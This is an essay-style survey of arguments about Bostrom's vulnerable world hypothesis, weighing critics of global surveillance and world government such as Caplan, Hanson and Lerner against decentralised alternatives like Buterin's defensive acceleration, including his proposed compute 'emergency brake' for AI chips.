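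Control might also create some of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism has radicalised many of those who would destroy civilisation. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence of how common such people are. On the earlier calculation, even doubling the number of would-be destroyers would raise the risk from easy nukes by only about 8 per cent, so the effect is a weaker objection to surveillance than the danger of tyranny itself.

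Nielsen would try to lower *q*. He asks whether engineers could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave other freedoms alone. He finds it encouraging that past systems had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious room for improvement. He is also surprised by how little harm companies such as Apple and Google seem to have done with what they know about their users. But their record is a poor guide to how a world authority would behave with the same information, because governments can restrain these companies and, as he says of Apple, they do not have the power of life and death over anyone.

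Bostrom argues that waiting for clearer evidence could leave no time to respond. Both superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they achieved only limited disarmament. Negotiating a treaty or building a surveillance system takes years, and there would be no time for either if a blogger worked out how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon that anybody could make. This is a good reason to prepare early, though it does not show that the preparations must include a world authority.

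Bostrom suggests starting with more limited measures, such as tracking biological materials and equipment, running background checks on laboratory staff and improving the detection of disease outbreaks. A government can adopt these without first settling whether some future invention would devastate civilization, and can drop them if they prove useless or oppressive. However, they protect only against dangers that someone has already thought of, so they don't address the unforeseen dangers on which his case for more general powers rests.

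## The case that a global authority is the greater danger

Bostrom's critics most fear the general powers he wants the world to consider. One of the best-known warnings is the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited with Ćirković. Caplan argues that an attempt to unite the world against other catastrophes could cause a worse one. Other critics worry more about incompetence than tyranny, or expect control to fail altogether. Some of these objections conflict, since a world government too incompetent to control technology might also be too incompetent to oppress everyone for a thousand years.

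### Lasting tyranny

Caplan begins with how the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended. Nazi Germany lost a war that Hitler could have avoided, since his generals wanted a less aggressive policy and he faced no serious opposition at home. Stalin and Mao took fewer risks abroad and ruled until they died. Their successors changed the systems they left. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming. Caplan rejects the idea that these systems changed because they had become unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

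Such a regime is most vulnerable when power passes to a new leader. Caplan thinks new leaders softened mainly because freer countries existed. News that people abroad were richer and happier leaked in, and senior officials, who were the most likely to travel, lost faith in their system. A regime can shut out foreign influence, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it cannot borrow ideas, and it may fall so far behind that foreign states can remove it at little risk to themselves.

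A totalitarian world state would escape this problem because, as Bostrom also noted, it would have no better-run neighbours and no rivals to overtake it. Stagnation might even help it, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". Technology could also make succession safer for the regime. Caplan doesn't expect better surveillance of the public to matter much, because past regimes kept control without it. But those regimes could not find the secret doubters inside the ruling party. Brain scans or genetic tests might expose them, and longer lifespans might let one leader rule indefinitely.

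Caplan then estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to decide | 3% |
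| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

He offers these figures to make disagreements precise, not as measurements. He also wrote on the economics site Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario.

Caplan's figures imply that the chance of a single world state is at most about 20 per cent, since 20 per cent of 25 per cent already equals his overall 5 per cent. They also imply that the risk is 250 times as high under a world state as with the present number of countries, but that ratio doesn't quite measure the effect of founding one. The 25 per cent covers every way the number of countries could fall to one, including conquest by a regime that was already totalitarian. Caplan expects a world government to begin democratically or not at all, so for him nearly all of the risk is that a democratic one decays. A reader who thinks conquest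 more likely should attribute less of the risk to peaceful union.

If these figures are right and the two disasters would be equally bad, a world state would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 25 percentage points to be worthwhile. It could easily do so if the vulnerable world hypothesis were true. Caplan accepts this. He says that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action, but he doubts most predictions of doom. He writes that countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich, while those that waged total war on it often starved.

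In correspondence that Caplan reports, Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Bostrom had already warned that one country might use a technological lead to subdue the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications would stop the leader from keeping its monopoly for long enough. His reply is plausible if the advantage lies in a secret that others can steal, but less so if the leader can improve its technology faster than others can copy it. Not every supporter of world government has insisted on achieving it democratically. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, Russell once argued that nuclear weapons made global government immediately necessary and that the only way to get it was to wage war on the Soviet Union.

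A world tyranny may also be less durable than Caplan fears. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, points out that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. Caplan himself writes that the reformers were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain totalitarianism, and leaders could feel that way without ever seeing a foreign country. Russell expected secure rulers to soften for much the same reason. However, Caplan's estimates leave out an authoritarian world state, which would demand obedience but not try to remake its subjects. He says that authoritarian regimes have been durable even with free neighbours, so a lasting world tyranny may be more likely to be authoritarian than totalitarian.

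The most important reply for practical policy is that a body with a limited mandate is not a world state. The journalist Robert Wright, whom Caplan quotes, asked whether people would rather let an international inspector search their freezer for anthrax or live in fear of a biological attack. Such an inspectorate leaves the number of countries unchanged, so Caplan's figure for it should be close to 0.1 per cent. Caplan calls this best-case thinking and expects limited bodies to grow. For example, a global environmental agency strong enough to succeed would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental rules affect the whole economy. He also cites the European Union, which grew out of an economic community. But Britain has left the Union since he wrote, which shows that members may be able to leave even a very ambitious body. Caplan's argument is therefore strong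 against a world state with general powers but much weaker against an agency with one task, as long as its members can still leave or abolish it.

A world government could do harm without becoming a tyranny. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that it would end "foot voting", in which people escape bad policies by moving to another country. Caplan adds that governments treat people better when they fear losing them and their capital, and that it is easier to see which policies work when different countries try different ones. A world federation could preserve some of this by leaving most laws to its provinces and letting people move between them. Many people would then have more places to go than they do now, since immigration rules keep them out of most countries, but they still could not escape the federation's own laws.

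### Decay without competitors

The economist Robin Hanson doubts both that small groups are becoming more dangerous and that a world government would cope well if they were. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), a blog post about Bostrom's paper, he complains that Bostrom looks for new advantages of stronger governance without looking for new disadvantages. He also says he has never seen a data series showing that small groups can do more harm than they used to. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles have about the same theoretical lethality per dollar and saw no strong trend in the damage that small groups do.

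This is good evidence against anyone who says the trend is already visible, but Bostrom's paper doesn't depend on a trend. His black ball would be a sudden break from the past, and the data could look just as they do in Hanson's post until someone drew it. Lethality per dollar is also a poor guide to what thieves can do, because they don't pay for the weapons they steal. Evidence that ends in 2018 cannot settle what later biology or software makes possible. Hanson has a better point when he borrows the lawyers' warning that bad cases make bad law. Anyone can invent an extreme and unlikely story to justify more governance or less, and we have no reliable way to weigh such stories against each other.

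Hanson's more original worry is that a world government would rot. *Will World Government Rot?* contrasts systems that improve with time, such as the biosphere or an industry with many competing firms, with systems that decay, such as a single organism or a large computer program. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new hardware, they tie together parts that used to work separately, which makes each further change harder. Eventually the owners usually discard the program and write a new one. Hanson thinks that legal systems become tangled in a similar way and that empires may too.

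New firms can replace those that decay, but nothing outside a world government could replace it if it decayed. Hanson thinks some of this danger already exists without a world state. Officials and experts in fields such as medicine, finance and nuclear power belong to an international community, and few countries depart far from its consensus. If he is right, even a shared norm, the weakest kind of coordination, could do some of the damage people fear from a central authority.

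The comparison with software is suggestive, but Hanson leaves open whether it fits. Some of his evidence counts against it, since he reports that older firms grow more slowly but are no more likely to die. He later added a 2023 paper by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, *The vulnerability of aging states*, which he says shows that ancient states decayed with time. He also asks whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough to prevent such decay. A treaty could go further by expiring every twenty years unless its members renewed it, which would force them to rebuild the institution or let it die.

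Decay would also make Caplan's thousand-year tyranny less likely. Caplan expects stagnation to keep a world government stable, while Hanson expects stagnation to weaken it. Both could be right if a decaying government survived because nobody was left to replace it. But if it collapsed, the tyranny would end, and everything that depended on the government would be in trouble everywhere at once.

Hanson calls global governance a "single point of failure" for the same reason. Suppose that each government has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making a fatal decision. One world government would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. If there were ten independent states and each could ruin only itself, some of them would almost certainly survive. But if each could destroy everybody, humanity's chance of surviving would fall to about 37 per cent. Independent states are therefore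 safer while disasters stay local, but more dangerous once any one of them can ruin the whole world, which is the case that worries Bostrom.

Hanson used to take some comfort in thinking that present forms of government are not competent enough to run the world, so a world government would probably not last long. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he worries that "futarchy", a system he has long proposed, could make a world government practical if it worked. Under futarchy, people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world government that aimed to last as long as possible and please its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while humanity declined comfortably towards extinction. He thinks futarchy with a better goal could take humanity to the stars.

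In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson expects well-run places to get worse faster if their goals are bad and improve faster if their goals are good. He thinks this variety would be useful in the long run. That is reasonable with many places, since people can copy the successes and abandon the failures, but a competent world government would have to get its goals right the first time.

### Many attempts or one

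Craig Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, where Caplan and Hanson have also taught, thinks that separate countries are better at solving problems than a global authority would be. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2018) begins with experts' poor record of predicting danger. Few people expected the Soviet Union to disappear in 1991, and before September 2001 almost no analyst imagined terrorists using airliners as weapons. Lerner argues that a single institution makes such mistakes more likely because it rewards analysts for telling their superiors what they want to hear. Analysts who disagree annoy their colleagues and may have left the institution by the time events prove them right.

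He supports this with some arithmetic. Suppose that ten teams of five people work on a problem, and that each team has a 10 per cent chance of solving it. If the teams are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Lerner thinks this is considerably better than the fifty people would do together, though he gives no figure for the large team. He cautions that separate teams may not be independent. The space shuttle *Challenger* had several seals on its rocket boosters so that one could fail safely, but freezing weather affected them all in the same way. Teams that share a profession and its assumptions may also fail together, so he wants them to come from different cultures.

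The calculation supports Lerner's argument when one success is enough to solve a problem, such as finding a vaccine or deflecting an asteroid, but it counts against him when one failure is enough to cause a disaster. If ten independent laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of releasing a deadly pathogen, the chance that at least one does is also 65 per cent. His argument is therefore a good reason to keep many laboratories working on defences, but not to let each one set its own safety rules.

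Lerner adds that people work harder for their country than for mankind. He cites the race to the Moon and the Manhattan Project, which he describes as an essentially American effort that moved quickly because its lines of political accountability were clear. But the Manhattan Project is an odd model for protecting humanity, because it produced one of the weapons that humanity now needs protection from. It also isn't a good example of accountability, because the government hid it from voters and nearly all of Congress. His example of asteroids is better, since the American space agency NASA, which Congress oversees, has done most of the work of finding those that pass near the Earth.

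Lerner's main concern about accountability does not depend on these examples. A vote means something only when everyone knows who may take part and how the votes will be counted. Lerner thinks the phrase "global governance" hides the lack of such rules and lets officials claim to act for a majority that never voted. The problem is most serious when informal networks of experts and regulators make the rules. A treaty is easier to defend, because each country's institutions ratify it and can usually withdraw from it. Lerner himself notes that the United States Constitution provides for treaties.

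### What governments do with power

A world authority might have all the power it needed to reduce danger and still not use it. Many governments could tax carbon emissions but subsidise fossil fuels instead. Economists usually explain such policies by pointing out that a small group gains a lot from a subsidy and lobbies hard for it, while everyone else loses too little to notice. A larger state makes this worse. If a world government took one dollar a year from each of eight billion people, it could give its favourites US$8 billion, and hardly anyone would lose enough to bother objecting.

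Governments have also killed enormous numbers of their own subjects, through massacres and famines caused by their policies. A world authority might end wars between states, but it would not remove this danger. It would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it reasons to silence critics and block inventions that might strengthen other groups. It would also have a reason to seek dangerous weapons. Bostrom allows that the global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter states from breaking away, so the body responsible for protecting the world from such weapons could end up owning most of them.

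*Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, published by the transhumanist think tank IEET, defends stronger global institutions and says that transhumanists notice only the visible harm that governments do. It argues that even Stalin's worst excesses affected the average person less than life in Somalia without a government. This is a fair reply to people who want no government at all, but most critics of a world authority want to keep the many governments that exist, and the example of Somalia is little evidence against their view.

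A stronger defence is that officials would die in an extinction event along with everybody else. They can ignore the harm from a bad farm subsidy, but not a pathogen that would kill their families. This gives them a good reason to prevent extinction, though a much weaker one to prevent disasters they could survive in a shelter. Bostrom writes that "effective" global governance would make some of these problems trivial, because it could forbid states to use the dangerous technology. The critics are right that making it effective is most of the difficulty. Anyone proposing a new authority has to explain what powers its officials would need and why they would want to use them as intended.

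### Whether control would work at all

Some critics oppose global control because they expect it to fail. Lerner argues that even a global danger does not threaten all countries equally. A moderate rise in temperature might increase harvests in Russia and Canada. Countries that lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology would give up the most by accepting limits, so they have the least reason to agree. Lerner also doubts that scientists would obey voluntary codes when breaking them could bring money and fame. He thinks they could do the dangerous work cheaply and in secret, and that only inspectors with alarming powers could find them.

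Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a similar case against global control of AI. He expects rival powers to ignore limits that get in their way, and he fears the surveillance that serious enforcement would require. He prefers looser arrangements, such as professional standards and regular contact between governments.

Controls can make matters worse if only peaceful users obey them. Bostrom would discourage the laser enrichment of uranium, for example. If governments banned it, companies such as General Electric and Hitachi, which want fuel for power stations, would be more likely to comply than North Korea. The ban might then stop much of the useful work but little of the dangerous work.

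These are serious objections to a control that has to be perfect, as it would if one hidden laboratory could end civilisation, but most controls do not. A rule that halves the number of groups trying to build a weapon, or delays them by ten years, reduces the risk and gives others time to prepare defences. How well it works also depends on how easy the activity is to detect. Lerner thought that small groups could work on artificial intelligence undetected, but this is no longer true of the leading systems, which need huge data centres. He is also not wholly consistent about voluntary codes, since later in the same article he recommends that computer scientists adopt guidelines like those that biologists agreed at Asilomar in California in 1975.

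Controls could fail to stop determined cheats and still oppress everyone who obeys them, so the prospect of failure is little comfort to anyone who fears tyranny. A government that failed repeatedly might also demand more power each time, which is a good reason to agree in advance on what would count as failure and what would happen then.

### The case for free development

The critics also argue that people who are free to experiment will find protection sooner than a central authority would. Max More, the founder of extropianism, generalized this idea in his 2004 Proactionary Principle. He wrote it in opposition to the precautionary principle, which in its stronger versions puts the burden of proof on people who want to try something new. More treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable in itself. He wants regulators to judge risks by the available science rather than popular fear,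 count the benefits a restriction would prevent, and keep restrictions proportionate to the danger.

None of this rules out international control. If a technology could kill billions, a very strict rule might be proportionate. More's principle is most useful in ordinary cases, where regulators tend to notice patients harmed by a new drug but overlook those who die waiting for it. It gives less guidance about a black ball, because there may be no science yet to judge it by and no chance to correct a mistake.

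William Gillis, a transhumanist and anarchist, makes the more radical claim that controlling technology centrally means destroying most of what makes it useful. A computer that can run any program shows why this is plausible. Its owner can use it in ways its maker never thought of, including to write dangerous software. To rule out every dangerous use, an authority would have to restrict the machine to an approved list of programs, which would take away most of its value to the owner. The argument is much weaker where the danger comes from one narrow component. A DNA synthesizer designed not to make dangerous pathogens, as Church proposed, would still be useful to nearly everyone.

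More and Gillis both oppose central control, but they disagree about the alternative. More trusts markets, while Gillis rejects rule by anyone, so he would also object to a world in which a few companies owned the decisive machines. Opposing a world state therefore does not necessarily mean supporting leaving technology to whoever can afford it.

Caplan would leave individuals free and scrutinise governments heavily. If parents could choose their children's genes, he expects their choices to be about as diverse as the parents themselves, whereas a government would be tempted to breed obedient citizens. His estimate of the chance of lasting tyranny therefore rises from 3 to 10 per cent when governments regulate genetic screening extensively. The rule works well for technologies that mostly affect the people who choose them, but not for a pathogen, where the individual's freedom is the source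 of the danger.

Some opponents of control use Bostrom's urn to argue against him. They suppose that every black ball has an antidote among the white ones, as a vaccine is the antidote to a virus. Faster and more varied research would then be safer because it would shorten the wait for the antidote. Suppose an urn holds 100 inventions, including one black ball and its antidote. If humanity draws one at a time, the antidote has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. If it draws ten at a time, the two have a 9 per cent chance of coming out together, and if that counts as safe, the overall chance of safety rises to about 55 per cent. Drawing fifty at a time would raise it to about 75 per cent.

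The improvement is real but small unless research becomes enormously more parallel. The model also makes two optimistic assumptions, that an antidote always exists and that an invention is ready as soon as someone thinks of it. A virus may need only one release, while a vaccine needs factories, trials and billions of doses, so a world that discovered both on the same day could still suffer a terrible pandemic. Faster research helps only if production and distribution speed up as well. There is still a good argument for funding vaccines, detectors and other defences, but few supporters of global control would oppose that.

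### Fear as a route to power

Several of these critics suspect that talk of catastrophe is itself a political danger. Caplan writes that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can save the world. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, made the point in religious terms in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*. He suggested that the Antichrist would take over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising to prevent it. He used "Armageddon" to mean dangers such as nuclear war and runaway AI, and he feared a world government that stopped technological progress in the name of safety.

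Thiel describes a real temptation, and governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they were slow to give back. But a danger can be real even if a would-be tyrant exploits it, and people who want power can exploit other fears just as well. Caplan takes an example from George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian states divide the world and keep their subjects loyal through endless war. The novel has no world government, yet none of the three states has a free neighbour to embarrass it. Douthat raised a more awkward difficulty when he suggested to Thiel that an Antichrist might find Palantir's technology very useful. A private company can develop the technology to watch everybody long before a world state exists to buy it.

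## The case for coordination without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears private concentrations of power as well as public ones. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he complains that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and trust it to act wisely. One of his examples is OpenAI, an AI company whose five-person board had just tried to dismiss the chief executive and would not explain why until employees threatened to quit. But Buterin also takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, so he doesn't want to leave progress unguided. Several other writers similarly accept that unguided progress is dangerous but deny that the remedy must be a single authority.

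### Defensive acceleration

Buterin calls his programme "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration and comes from "effective accelerationism", a movement that champions fast technological progress. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make protecting people easier than attacking them, especially those that work without a central controller. He sorts these technologies into four kinds.

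| Kind of defence | What it protects against | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War damage and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local self-sufficiency |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, fast vaccines, early detection |
| Cyber | Attacks where it is easy to agree who the attacker is | Secure chips, hardened operating systems |
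| Information | Deception, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Prediction markets, Community Notes |

Community Notes attaches a correction to a post on the social network X when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction. Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is an even more underrated physical defence than missile shields, because he expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.

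Buterin expects defence to protect freedom as well as safety, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a protector. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers if computers are secure, and less reason to pursue people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he adds that where attack is easy, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in power permanently.

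Buterin's main historical example is Switzerland, which has kept its decentralised democracy partly because mountains make it hard to invade. He contrasts it with the open steppes of Eurasia. These cases are suggestive, but many mountainous countries have been neither peaceful nor free. Defence can also protect an oppressor. An easily defended castle helps its lord dominate the peasants outside. Buterin recognises this, and says he wants defence like Switzerland's, not like that of feudal lords. To suit his programme, a technology must therefore favour defence and be something ordinary people can use.

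### Clean air and vaccines against an engineered pandemic

Buterin models biological defence on the work of the nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning the water supply. Clean water protects everyone who drinks it, whether or not they follow health advice. He wants to do the same for air with filters, better ventilation and far-UVC lamps, which use a form of ultraviolet light to kill germs. Sewage tests would give early warning, and local laboratories would make vaccines from published instructions. He thinks people around the world could have a vaccine or another preventive within a month of a pandemic starting.

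In his 2025 essay, he imagines an outbreak in 2042. Pocket devices test the air and beep when they detect the virus. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when they hear the beep and stay at home if they test positive. Because filters have already slowed the virus, this is enough to end the outbreak within two months, and no government has to compel anybody.

A simple calculation shows how these measures work together. Suppose that terrorists infect 100 people with an airborne virus, and that each infected person infects three others after five days. The sixth round of infections, on day 30, would reach about 73,000 people. If cleaner air halved transmission, that round would reach only about 1,100, giving vaccine makers more time. But if the vaccine took 100 days instead of 30, the twentieth round, on day 100, would still reach about 330,000.

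Cleaner air would not stop this outbreak by itself, since each infected person would still infect an average of 1.5 others. If 60 per cent of people also took precautions that halved the number they infected, the average would fall to 1.05 and the outbreak would still grow, but slowly. If the precautions cut that number by two-thirds, the average would fall to 0.9 and the outbreak would shrink. Buterin's story therefore depends on how well the masks and tests work, which he doesn't specify.

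These defences have several gaps. With a virus as contagious as measles, each person might infect 15 others. Even if cleaner air halved that and 60 per cent of people infected nobody, the average would still be 3, the same as for the first virus with no protection. An attacker who knew about the filters could also choose a disease that spreads through food or insects, or one that stays hidden for months. Vaccines may fail too. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) recounts that researchers accidentally made mousepox lethal, and that later work nearly perfected the effect, even against vaccinated mice.

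Still, the filters would reduce ordinary infections even if nobody ever attacked. A country that cleans its own air also becomes safer whatever its rivals do, which is an important advantage over relinquishment.

### Changing the order of inventions

Defensive acceleration is a form of differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed as a way to make defences arrive before the dangers they protect against. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at the University of Oxford set out the principle at length in 2022, and Buterin acknowledges that defensive acceleration has roots in this literature. The principle concerns the order in which technologies arrive, so nobody has to give one up for good. As Nielsen points out, long-range nuclear missiles have different consequences if an effective missile shield exists before many countries deploy them.

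Suppose that a weapon will arrive in year 10 and a defence against it in year 15, and that each year in between carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The total chance of disaster is about 23 per cent. One country can invest in the defence and bring it forward by three years without anyone else's agreement. This cuts the gap to two years and the chance of disaster to about 10 per cent. If the country leading the weapon's development also waits, but a rival is a year behind, the gap shrinks by just one more year. To close it completely, the rival has to wait too. A single country can therefore speed up a defence largely on its own, but slowing a weapon down usually requires everyone who might build it to wait.

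Someone also has to decide which technologies are defensive. The mathematician John von Neumann, whom Nielsen quotes, wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together "to separate the lions from the lambs". Buterin agrees that the boundary is blurred. He classes nuclear weapons as offensive but nuclear power as neutral, and argues that unclear cases do not discredit the principle. His argument is reasonable for air filters, which are hard to turn into weapons, but less convincing for artificial intelligence, since the same system might help one person find a flaw in a program to repair it and another find it to exploit it.

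### Buterin's emergency brake

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that his defences might take decades to build, while AI that matches humans could arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that. That would not leave enough time to build the defences unless someone also slowed AI development.

His first answer is legal liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause. He would apply it to users of AI systems and to the companies that build them or offer them as a service. He suggests extending it to owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to do catastrophic damage, so everyone has a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

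Liability doesn't require legislators to predict how the technology will develop. By contrast, a proposed California law, SB-1047, would have covered models that cost more than US$100 million to train, and Buterin notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about US$6 million. But he admits that liability would not restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster. A court also could not collect damages after human extinction, so liability works best against harms that a company could survive and pay for.

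If liability were not enough, Buterin would accept a mechanism for cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that let it keep running only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would apply to all the chips at once, so nobody could stop a rival's machines and keep their own running. Consumer computers would be exempt.

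This is a lot of central power for a critic of centralisation to accept. Each of the three bodies could halt nearly all advanced AI by refusing to sign, and could threaten to do so to win some other dispute. Their power would still be much narrower than a world government's, because they could not tell anybody what to build or favour one company over another. The scheme would also need a treaty that includes every country able to make such chips, inspections to catch secret production, and some way to deal with chips already in use.

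Buterin calls liability and the brake stopgaps, because he expects that within about five years a laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer does now. He also rejects the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control, and that any limits should apply equally to everyone.

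In 2026, Buterin continued to argue for choosing a direction rather than accelerating in general. In a February post, he proposed tools that would let people use AI models privately and check their behaviour with cryptography (Neil, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure*). By November he supported slowing the growth of computing even without an emergency, writing that this "seems quite net good" (Frances, 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*). He argued that better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years, or sooner, what larger ones could do in two, and that the world could use the extra time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological dangers. He expected science to lose much less time than AI, because many other things hold research back.

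This is a change of emphasis from 2023, when he was very uneasy about arguments for slowing technology. His post defended local opponents of data centres. Days earlier, voters in ten American states had decided 41 local ballot measures, 28 of which proposed limits on construction. Such votes can slow construction without a global authority, but companies can often build elsewhere. His own estimate also implies that a slowdown could achieve a delay of about two years at most.

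### Who pays for defence?

Nielsen asks more generally why societies sometimes provide too little safety. He observes that science gives individuals and small groups more power to do harm, yet people have become much safer over the past four centuries. He suggests that better cooperation, norms and institutions have so far increased the supply of safety faster than technology increased the danger. He does not think this will continue automatically, and he expects superintelligent AI to make it much harder to sustain.

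Nielsen calls his answer "coceleration", which means accelerating safety along with technical capabilities. He thinks a wise optimist should understand the risks in detail and work to overcome them. Optimists who deny the risks remind him of a cancer patient who decides to think positively and carry on as though nothing were wrong. He also argues that making AI obedient is not enough, because a powerful, obedient system could serve a doomsday cult. Much of the necessary safety lies outside the technology, in society and the environment, such as a population's immunity to a virus.

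He expects markets to fail to supply some kinds of safety and to work against others. Suppose a vaccine design costs 10 to develop and would be worth 3 to each of ten countries. Together they would gain 30, but no country would pay 10 to gain 3. If one large country would gain 12, it would pay for the design itself, and the others could use it for free. This helps explain why the United States has done most of the work of finding dangerous asteroids. Countries acting in their own interest can therefore fund some global defences without a global tax, but not those from which no single country gains enough.

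Buterin accepts that his programme has a funding problem. He wants vaccines and other defences to be open source, so that people can inspect and copy them, but this makes them harder to sell. One of his remedies is quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project receives US$10,000 if 100 people give US$1 each, but only US$100 if one person gives US$100. This rewards wide support, but in the first case somebody still has to provide the US$9,900 that the contributors did not give.

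Buterin also reports that quadratic funding can become a popularity contest. His newer method, "deep funding", asks jurors to compare the value of two projects at a time, and uses competing AI models to extend their judgements to thousands of other projects. This might improve how a fund spends its money, but it doesn't raise any. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) makes the related criticism that Buterin says profit will not produce the right technologies but doesn't specify how markets should change. Liability, which Buterin added later, is a partial answer. National taxes could supply much of the remaining funding, so paying for defence requires governments but not necessarily a world government.

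### When attack stays easier

Defensive acceleration is least effective against what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", which are simple, cheap methods that would let a person or small group with ordinary resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks people are likely to discover some if present institutions continue. He is most concerned about "dominant" recipes, which are extremely difficult to defend against whatever else people have invented. If someone found an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, he thinks the only protection would probably be to suppress the research that led to it. He considers this example implausible, but takes self-copying nanomachines more seriously.

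A dominant recipe would leave Buterin's programme with no defence to accelerate. By his own account, a world that favours attackers ends in either catastrophe or rule by a protector. His optimism also relies on civilisation later fixing the problems it creates, as it did with urban smog. London survived the Great Smog of 1952 and had decades to clean its air, but civilisation may not recover from a disaster that kills almost everyone.

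Buterin's experience with funding also suggests that decentralised methods are better at supporting good projects than at stopping bad ones. He once proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many users hated the idea. He concluded that decentralised systems for dealing with harmful acts are very hard to design, and that this is why even democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board.

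One reply is that better defences can reduce the number of recipes that would work, because a technology's danger usually depends on its surroundings. Another is that suppressing one narrow line of research does not require a government with general powers. Nielsen also notes that humans have given up or restricted profitable products such as asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These examples are encouraging, but a few people breaking the rules on asbestos could not have destroyed civilisation, whereas with a dominant recipe someone would have to catch almost every violation. Nielsen's earlier idea of surveillance with strong guarantees against abuse therefore remains relevant even to people who mainly want better defences.

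### Does steering need the same agreement as stopping?

The futurist David Wood wants democratic politics to guide technology without stopping it. Wood (2015), in *Four political futures*, compares four positions.

| Position | What its supporters believe | Wood's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Technosceptical | Technological change will slow down by itself | Advances in one field speed up others |
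| Technoconservative | People must slow it before it does terrible harm | This would need worldwide agreement and would block cures |
| Technolibertarian | Inventors and free markets will solve the problems if governments stay out | It plays down the dangers and gives up on better government |
| Technoprogressive | Democratic societies should regulate technology and share its benefits | None, as this is his own position |

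Wood shares the libertarians' enthusiasm for technology and agrees that political intervention is often clumsy and self-serving. But he thinks people should try to improve politics instead of giving up on it. He quotes the Technoprogressive Declaration of November 2014, which held that human emancipation needs both technological progress and democracy. Its supporters wanted governments to regulate technologies well and make them available to everyone, and to guarantee people an income, healthcare and education.

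Wood objects to the technoconservatives that no company or country could slow technology alone. This is also a problem for his own proposal to steer technology, because strict rules in one country may move dangerous work to another. Steering technology would then need the same global coordination as stopping it.

The strength of the objection depends on what the steering involves. Buterin gives two environmental examples. Solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern led companies and governments to fund research, and other countries could then buy them without first joining a treaty. The ozone layer began to recover because of a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Improving a defence or a safe substitute is often like developing solar panels, while restraining something profitable but dangerous is more like protecting the ozone layer.

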